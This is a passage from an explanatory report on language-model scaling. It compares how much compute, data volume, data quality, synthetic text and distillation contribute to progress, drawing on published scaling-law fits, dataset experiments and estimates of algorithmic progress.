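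L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla, published | Gopher, published | Chinchilla, corrected | Gopher, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.251 | 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Total | 1.937 | 1.993 | 1.974 | 2.000 |

In the corrected version, limited data accounts for about half of Chinchilla's loss above the floor, and for almost three quarters of Gopher's. The even split follows from the rule. Making a model 1% larger lowers the parameter term by about α percent, but at fixed compute it also means 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β percent. The best balance is where the two effects cancel:

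α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give about 0.028 on both sides. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concluded that the original guidance holds up.

If parameters and tokens grow equally, each grows with the square root of compute. Five times as much compute each year therefore requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. That is close to the observed 2.4× to 2.5×, so developers needed most of the growth in training sets to use their growing compute well.

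The corrected formula can also show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla and increases compute 5× a year for five years, or 3,125-fold in total.

| Use of the extra compute | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| None (Chinchilla) | 0.157 |
| All on more parameters | 0.080 |
| All on more data | 0.085 |
| Equal growth of both | 0.037 |

With equal growth, the developer would reach 0.080 after only a 44-fold increase in compute. Without new data, about 98.6% of the final budget would therefore be wasted, and putting everything into data would be slightly worse. These figures are rough because they extend the formula far beyond the models used to fit it.

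### Why developers train beyond the rule

Llama 3 70B had ten times as many tokens per parameter as the rule advises. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. It ignores the computation needed to use the model afterwards, about 2 × N operations for every token the model reads or writes. A smaller model needs less computation per token for as long as it is in service.

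By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take 30% more compute, an additional 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But every token in use would save 2 × 35 billion operations, so the smaller model would be cheaper overall after

1.8 × 10^23 / (7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens

According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 125 billion tokens. At that rate, the company would recover the extra training cost in about 20 days.

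Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for small models, because the model has to generate many attempts during training. Patel and Han say that, for both reasons, frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the rule's ratio of tokens to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues found ratios that high mainly in small models. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had close to 100 times the rule's ratio, but the one with 70 billion had only ten times.

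This practice uses up text quickly. If all of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP had gone into pretraining, the rule would have given about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model a tenth of that size on 410 trillion tokens, which is close to all the text on the searchable web.

### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion.

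| Source | Estimated stock in tokens | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| All text on the internet, including private platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion | not estimated |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | not estimated |

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. This left an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. If the trends continued, a single training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training with five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule advises would use it up a year earlier.

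The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Grok 4, released in 2025, used a hundredth of that compute, and if compute grows 5× a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

Bengio and colleagues give a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, which recent training sets have already reached. The estimates differ mainly because only some of the text on the web counts as high quality. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by only 3% a year.

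How much web text is usable may depend on compute. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered public corpus, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens from a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of that collection and on filtered versions of the sample. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after many passes over the data. The researchers predict that training on the whole collection could give better results than training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or almost five more years of growth in training compute at the current rate.

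### What repeating the data achieves

The simplest way to get more out of a limited corpus is to train on it for more than one epoch, or full pass. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how useful repeated text is compared with new text. In one comparison, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

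They described the effect by replacing D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data

D' = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. Four epochs (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the unique data, almost as good as fresh text. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 times, and no number of epochs can be worth more than 16 times.

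The formula has a serious flaw, which Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged: it can't describe a model that gets worse. With enough repetition, a model starts to memorize its training text, and its loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh ones and add a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

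R × N/U

so it grows with each repeat, and faster for large models on small corpora.

For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the older formula gives an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the version with a more detailed penalty gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower perplexity, 17.7 compared with 19.3.

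*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after about four to five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models with 300. On the same corpus, larger models tolerated less repetition. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to four for a 2-billion-parameter model.

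Training beyond the Chinchilla rule therefore requires more tokens, but it also makes repetition easier, because a small model with a great deal of unique text can train on that text repeatedly with little harm to its performance. Nobody has published such measurements for frontier models, and the largest model in Chai and Xiong's experiments had only about 2 billion parameters.

Chai and Xiong also found that a fixed corpus limits how much compute is useful. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formulas gave the lowest predicted loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raised the predicted loss, whether it went into a larger model or more epochs.

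Better training methods can move this limit. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, makes memorizing harder, and Lovelace and colleagues found that increasing it tenfold cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues combined even stronger weight decay with larger models and with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, given unlimited compute, this combination could learn as much from 200 million tokens as standard training could from about a billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly masked parts of the text during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

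In these experiments, better algorithms and more compute substitute for new text. The results come from small models and may not carry over to large ones, although Kim and colleagues expect theirs to hold with more data.

Real training runs rarely repeat all their data equally. Chinchilla's training covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but only 13% of its computer code and 21% of its news articles. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the formulas to mixtures of scarce and plentiful sources.

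### Where more data could come from

Private text is the largest reserve of writing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging services hold about the same. Using this text would seriously violate people's privacy, several competing companies control it, and it is probably of lower quality than ordinary web pages. Even if one developer could use it all, it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

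Paying people to write more would be too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Developers already use other kinds of data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to a limited text corpus could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model trained on images and text together from early in pretraining, which its developers say improved its abilities with both. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video amounts to 10^15 to 10^16 tokens and that networked sensors produce 10^17 tokens a year. But a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, so these totals greatly overstate how much a language model could learn from these sources. Models can also generate training text, whose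 value depends mainly on its quality.

### Whether a shortage has slowed progress

By late 2026, there was no clear sign that a shortage of text had slowed AI progress overall. In November, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Patel and Han also see no positive reason to think that gains from data have stalled, though they did not test how well synthetic text can replace human writing.

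However, gains from reasoning could hide a slowdown in pretraining caused by scarce text. The ECI began to rise faster with the first reasoning models, and models without reasoning have gained only six points a year. Bengio and colleagues consider continued growth in data feasible until around 2030 and the supply after that unclear.

Training data is already scarce in mathematics, programming and languages with little written material, according to Lovelace and colleagues. Muennighoff and colleagues report that one widely used web collection contains only around 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering. By the Chinchilla rule, a single pass over that much text is enough to train a model with about 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's size.

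## How much the quality of data contributes

Two training sets of the same size can produce models of different ability. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites a comparison by Nvidia in which every model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training each one took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Models trained on Nvidia's corpus Nemotron-CC scored an average of 3 points higher across ten benchmarks than models trained on DCLM-Baseline, and 7 points higher than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus. Allen-Zhu's own change to the design of a model of that size added 0.8 points, although on a different set of 13 benchmarks.

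All three corpora come from the web archive Common Crawl. They differ in what their makers removed, kept and rewrote.

### From web pages to a training set

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *CuraWeb* how they made an English corpus of 2 trillion tokens at the Chinese company Meituan, starting with twelve years of Common Crawl.

| Step | Documents left | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
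| Text extraction | 184.9 billion | headers, footers, advertisements |
| Exact deduplication | 41.4 billion | identical copies |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 39.1 billion | spam and adult sites |
| Rules | 34.2 billion | malformed pages |
| Quality model | 23.2 billion | incoherent, incomplete or unsafe text |

These steps removed seven of every eight documents, most of them exact copies. The team then removed near-copies and sampled the final corpus from what remained, favoring informative documents and a wide range of subjects.

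Text extraction comes first because a web page is a file of code that mixes the article with menus and links. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports experiments that changed one step at a time and kept the model and its training the same. The main score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models with 1 billion parameters scored 24.1 and 24.5 when trained on text from two dedicated extraction programs, and 20.7 with the ready-made text files from Common Crawl, which many older public datasets used.

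To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and looks for matches. Finding near-copies takes a method such as MinHash. The program cuts each document into overlapping sequences of a few words, gives each sequence a number with a scrambling function, and records the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their sequences that they have in common. If two pages contain 100 different sequences between them and share 90, their smallest numbers will match for about 90% of scrambling functions. Repeating the process with a few hundred functions and counting the matches therefore gives a good estimate of how similar the pages are.

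MinHash misses pages that share a template but differ in the details, such as salary calculators for every American state. Li and colleagues found groups of hundreds of thousands of such pages by using a model to turn each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looking for similar lists. This is risky for technical writing, where different articles share much of their vocabulary. Among the most similar pairs, 37.5% were false matches. Requiring several matches before deleting a document reduced this to 28%. The benefit is also uncertain, because a similar method lowered the score in the *DataComp-LM* experiments from 27.5 to 27.1.

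Filtering rules remove pages with obvious faults, such as very few words or too many symbols. Li and colleagues found that the usual rules also remove useful text. One rule rejects a document if letters make up less than 80% of it, which removes garbled pages but also mathematics full of formulas. They lowered this minimum to 26% and exempted documents on mathematics, science and programming from all the rules. This kept 34.2 billion documents, compared with the 12.7 billion that the usual rules would have kept.

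Rules can't filter out muddled arguments, so developers also train a small model, called a classifier, to rate quality. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 500,000 documents, trained a model with 300 million parameters to predict the grades, and used it to score the whole collection. In their own tests, models with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 1.8% higher when trained on the finished corpus than on several well-known public corpora.

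DataComp-LM used an even simpler classifier, trained to distinguish about 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 random web pages, and kept the 10% of documents that most resembled the good examples. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. With 7-billion-parameter models, the score was 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Selecting pages by how many other pages linked to them gave worse results than not selecting at all.

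A classifier that selects clear explanations may suit question-and-answer tests, so part of its advantage could come from the style of the tests. Copied test questions don't explain this advantage, though. When the team deleted the MMLU questions and answer options it had found in the training text, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

The drawback of strict filtering is that it leaves less text and less variety. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), quality filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad data at scale, and a tiny collection of excellent documents is more useful for guiding a classifier than for training a model. In an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a model trained on the top 1% of documents did better at first, but had to repeat them so often that a model trained on a larger, slightly worse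 set overtook it. After 30 billion tokens, the first model's loss was 2.80 and the second's was 2.33.

Finally, developers mix the web text with other sources. DataComp-LM replaced a third of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, program code and answers from the website Stack Exchange. This raised the score of the older corpus C4 by 2.2 points but lowered DCLM-Baseline's score by 1.2. Once a web corpus is well filtered, traditional "high-quality" sources may add little to scores on general language tests, although models still need code and mathematics to do well in those subjects.

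Developers train recent models on much more than web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of web text, program code, PDF documents and large amounts of synthetic text (text written by a model). For the Korean model in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), developers extracted text from PDFs and used a small language model to rewrite Korean web pages. These additions came to trillions of tokens.

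### What a better dataset is worth in compute

The *DataComp-LM* experiments isolate the effect of the dataset. The scores below are for models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on about 140 billion tokens.

| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma-V1 | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu model reached only 41.9 with twice as many tokens, so using DCLM-Baseline instead saved more than half the compute. On 280 billion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model scored 48.9. Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size scored 49.2 after training on 2 trillion tokens, about seven times as many. That comparison isolates the effect of data quality less well, because the two models' developers also trained them differently. Llama 2 was still ahead on a wider set of 53 tasks.

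*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a tenfold gain in compute efficiency for DCLM-Baseline, but notes that most older web datasets in the study were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

### Old and new models on old and new data

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that measured data and model design together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Each recipe included the arrangement of layers, the optimizer and everything else except the data. Patel and Han trained a model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, using 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP per model, and made further comparisons with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

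Patel and Han could not use pretraining loss to compare the corpora, because loss depends on the text being predicted. A model trained on repetitive advertisements could predict more advertisements very well without having learned anything else. They instead scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, they took a score reached with the old recipe or corpus and found the smallest compute budget at which the new one matched it.

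At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, or 1.51× a year (range 1.45× to 1.57×). Six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7× gain, or 1.24× a year (range 1.19× to 1.29×).

Patel and Han also tested whether a new corpus helps only with a new recipe. They fitted each score in the grid as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. This sum explained 88% of the variance, and the other 12% includes random variation as well as any interaction between recipe and corpus. A good corpus therefore seems to have helped old and new recipes to a similar extent.

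Measured in compute, however, the two gains overlap. If they were fully independent, they would multiply to

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. (Scores can add up neatly even if compute gains don't multiply, because the compute needed for one more point varies with the score.) Assuming that both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, better data contributes 12× if it comes first, but only 15/3.7, or about 4×, if the better recipe comes first. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the joint gain is therefore somewhere between 52% and 92%. Data contributed at least half in either case.

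The experiment was very small. It used 10^19 operations, which one H100 could perform in about seven hours at 40% of its peak speed. The Chinchilla rule would suggest a model of roughly 290 million parameters for that budget. Grok 4 took 50 million times as much compute. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from nearly anything useful. Some improvements to models help only with more compute or longer texts, and they think the main benefit of model research was to make very large training runs possible. Both effects would make data look more important in a small experiment than at the frontier.

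The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because multiple-choice questions in everyday English cover little of what such sources teach. They also had limited resources to tune each recipe, and say the real uncertainty in the model gains is larger than their error bars. They did not test synthetic text or text written by experts, which could add to the gains from data.

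### Why the estimates differ

The 12× and 3× figures are compatible because they compare different datasets. The 3× is the spread among older corpora whose makers mostly relied on similar rules, and C4, Dolma-V1, RedPajama and RefinedWeb do have similar scores. The 12× covers 2019 to 2025, including the change to trained classifiers. DCLM-Baseline's tenfold gain also includes that change and is close to Patel and Han's result, even though the models were much larger.

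Studies that rely on loss may miss most of this gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on only one dataset. They estimated the gain from data selection at no more than 3× but left it out of their totals because they considered it too uncertain. Their low figure is therefore weak evidence against a large effect. For small and medium-sized models, a gain of about 10× since 2019 seems a reasonable estimate on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

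### Whether filtering still pays at large scale

Mohri and colleagues provide the strongest support for Patel and Han's doubt about large models. They found that, with enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did best on unfiltered text. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions. The mildest filter left half of the text, and the full DCLM-Baseline process left 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. Because that is very little text for any model, they also tested a DCLM-Baseline version with 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still did better eventually.

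Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. These harmed a model with 15 million parameters, but a model with 330 million eventually did better with most of the shuffled collections than without them. In a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, "France" and "Paris" still appear together, and a large model can apparently learn that association without getting worse at normal word order.

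False statements would be more harmful, because a model trained on many repetitions of the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. Mohri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to look for such errors in Common Crawl. In the four subjects they checked, pages that supported the right answer to a test question were more than ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

A larger pool of text greatly increases the compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on text from the RefinedWeb filter after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. From this trend, the researchers predict that filtering all of Common Crawl will stop improving results at around 10^30 FLOP. They expect filtering to remain important as long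 as compute is scarce, which they estimate is the case for every model trained so far.

Experiments with larger models gave similar results. Nvidia's comparison used almost 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and the choice of corpus still made a difference of up to 7 points. DataComp-LM also found that datasets ranked much the same when used to train models with 400 million parameters as with 7 billion (correlation 0.84). Nobody has published such a comparison at 10^26 FLOP, so the size of the gain for frontier models is unknown. A large developer will probably filter less strictly than a small one because it needs more tokens.

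### Text written by models

Developers can also improve a document instead of deleting it. A language model can rewrite a messy web page in the style of an encyclopedia, turn it into questions and answers, or write a new textbook chapter on the same subject. Nemotron-CC, the best corpus in Nvidia's comparison, contains a lot of rewritten text. Models learn a fact much less efficiently when it appears in only one form in the training data, and Allen-Zhu credits rewriting with helping them learn facts.

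In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when synthetic text helps. They measured every model's loss on the same set of other texts so that they could compare the datasets.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rewritten, two thirds web | same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
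| Only rewritten | no faster |
| Only synthetic textbooks | clearly worse |

The best share of rewritten text was about 30%. Larger models did not necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters. Some researchers fear "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' text gradually lose variety and accuracy. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rewritten web pages, but saw some signs with synthetic textbooks. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, while the concern about collapse is mainly over many rounds.

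The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. Kang and colleagues compared rewritten text with unfiltered web pages, so a good filter alone might have produced some of the improvement. The result for large amounts of data also relies partly on extrapolation, and synthetic text helped less as models grew.

The speed-up also leaves out the compute needed to write the text. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters rewrites 100 billion tokens for a training set of 300 billion. It has to read the original and write the new version, at about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so the rewriting takes

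2 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^10 = 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on the finished dataset takes only 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the rewritten text made training five times faster, the gain would be only about twofold after counting the computation used for rewriting. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same rewriting would add about 2% to the training computation, so nearly all of the fivefold gain would remain.

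### Distillation and the teacher's compute

The same accounting problem is more serious in distillation, where a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student can train on text that the teacher generated or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than ordinary text. After "she poured milk into her", a web page shows only one next word, such as "coffee". A teacher might assign 40% to "coffee", 30% to "tea" and 5% to "bowl", so the student learns three sensible answers from one example.

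DistilBERT, an early example, was a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute that BERT had needed. That looks like a 33-fold gain. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. If n students share the cost of one teacher, the gain for each is

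1 / (0.03 + 1/n)

which is slightly less than 1 for a single student, 7.7 for ten students and 25 for a hundred. Distillation therefore saves a lot of compute when a company already has a large model and wants many cheap ones.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found limits to distillation even when the teacher's compute is not counted. The student learns more from ordinary training if the teacher is too small or poorly trained, or if the student has enough compute of its own.

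*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that models become about 3× more efficient to run each year, but attributes most of the improvement to distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one. Even some leading models may have been trained this way. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

### The argument that most software progress is better data

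The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that is far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although its architecture and training setup are almost the same. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to improve the skills that models are tested on.

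Millidge also points to spending on training data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which Millidge says came mostly from AI companies. The money pays for questions and worked answers written by doctors, scientists and other experts, and increasingly for practice tasks used in reinforcement learning.

The essay relies on experience in the field, and Millidge admits that it offers no detailed evidence. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 also mixes quality with volume, because Qwen3's training set is larger. And if developers tailor their data to the benchmarks, part of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Millidge proposed a better test, training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on data from each year, and bet that most of the gain would come from the data. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment a year later, and at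 its small scale most of the gain did come from the data.

Epoch AI partly agrees with Millidge. Its best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate efficiency would have improved about a millionfold. The two architectures don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

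Epoch AI's main doubt is whether better data can account for all of the measured progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. An earlier statistical analysis by Epoch AI's researchers attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the method could reverse that result. Epoch AI therefore gives some of the credit to a few algorithms whose benefits grow with compute.

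### Whether better data counts as data or as algorithms

Better data can reasonably be counted as algorithmic progress. The filters that select training data are programs that researchers invent and test like any other method, and they work on web pages that were already available. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could have found many past improvements simply by training models on different data. For measuring how much progress came from research, filters belong in the same category as optimizers.

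To explain what makes a model better, it is more useful to count gains from better text as data than as algorithms. DataComp-LM and Patel and Han both showed that a developer can get a better model by switching to a better corpus without changing the training program. Data gains also have different limits from algorithmic gains. A better optimizer works on any text, while filters can only select from existing text, and expert writing costs money for every page. Synthetic text and distillation also count as data, but the compute used by the model that produced the text should be counted too.

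The answer depends heavily on whether better data counts as a data contribution or an algorithmic one. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data accounts for about 66% of the two separate gains combined on a logarithmic scale (ln 12.0 compared with ln 3.7). If that improvement counts as data, data contributed about twice as much as algorithms at the experiment's scale. If it counts as algorithms, both gains are algorithmic, and data contributes only through its volume, which needs matching compute to be useful.

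Improvements in data quality give little support to the popular claim about "big data", which concerns volume. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were much better than models trained on the same number of tokens from older corpora, and the dataset's makers achieved this by discarding about 98% of the text they started with.

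## What better algorithms contribute

In Patel and Han's small experiment, six years of better model recipes cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× a year. The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3× a year, and newer estimates go as high as 60×. Part of the gap exists because most of these estimates count better training text as better algorithms. Much of the rest seems to depend on how much compute the models used and which older model the researchers compared them with.

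### Estimating the rate from past models

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how quickly the minimum training compute for reaching it falls. If one model needed 10^23 FLOP in 2022 and another matched it with 10^22 in 2024, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2× a year. Few models perform near any given level, so the method sometimes gives absurd results, such as the 30,000× a year that Epoch AI mentions. The result also depends on the level chosen. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% it halved every 0.67 months.

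Other researchers fit one formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231. For each they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on a standard test text. They then fitted a scaling law in which every parameter and every token becomes more useful each year:

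L = E + A/(N × e^(a × t))^α + B/(D × e^(b × t))^β

Here t is the time in years, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate a + b. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula and estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7× reduction a year, which most people round to 3×.

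Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and calculated that better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. (Later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023.) Actual training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it accounted for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. In a separate analysis of the fitted formula, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

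Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they warned that the value of a method can change with scale. Models also became larger and better designed at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Faster estimates from newer models

In 2025, Ho and colleagues returned to the question with their combined scale for AI benchmarks. They assumed that

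capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is what a model gains from more compute with the same methods and data, and b is the quality of those methods and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

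e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year. This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20×, and the researchers could not explain why the two differ so much.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much growth in compute alone would have produced the observed growth in time horizons, subtracted the actual growth in compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. They estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, including gains from post-training. The uncertainty is large because they estimated the effect of compute from only two model families,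 Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's achievement falls. For 2023 to 2025, it estimates a rate of 16× or 60× a year, depending on how one averages across capability levels. This may be well above the rate at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the stronger model's output.

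Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high estimates. Excluding them lowered the 60× estimate to 44× but did not change the 16× estimate, and the critic withdrew the objection. Two other problems remain. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer.

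| Estimate | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9×–37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1×–50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2×–50× |
| MIRI, catch-up expected over the following year | 20× | 2×–200× |

The ranges for the two best guesses, from Epoch AI and MIRI, are 80% intervals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether automated AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware. The rate the estimates disagree on accounted for 45% of the model's uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

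The falling cost of matching GPT-2 points to the low end. Nanochat, a small public training project, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, while OpenAI's training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 2.5× from software tuned to the chips, and 5× from better learning algorithms. The split is a guess, but 5× over seven years is 1.26× a year, almost the same as the rate Patel and Han measured.

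### When better laboratories choose different amounts of data

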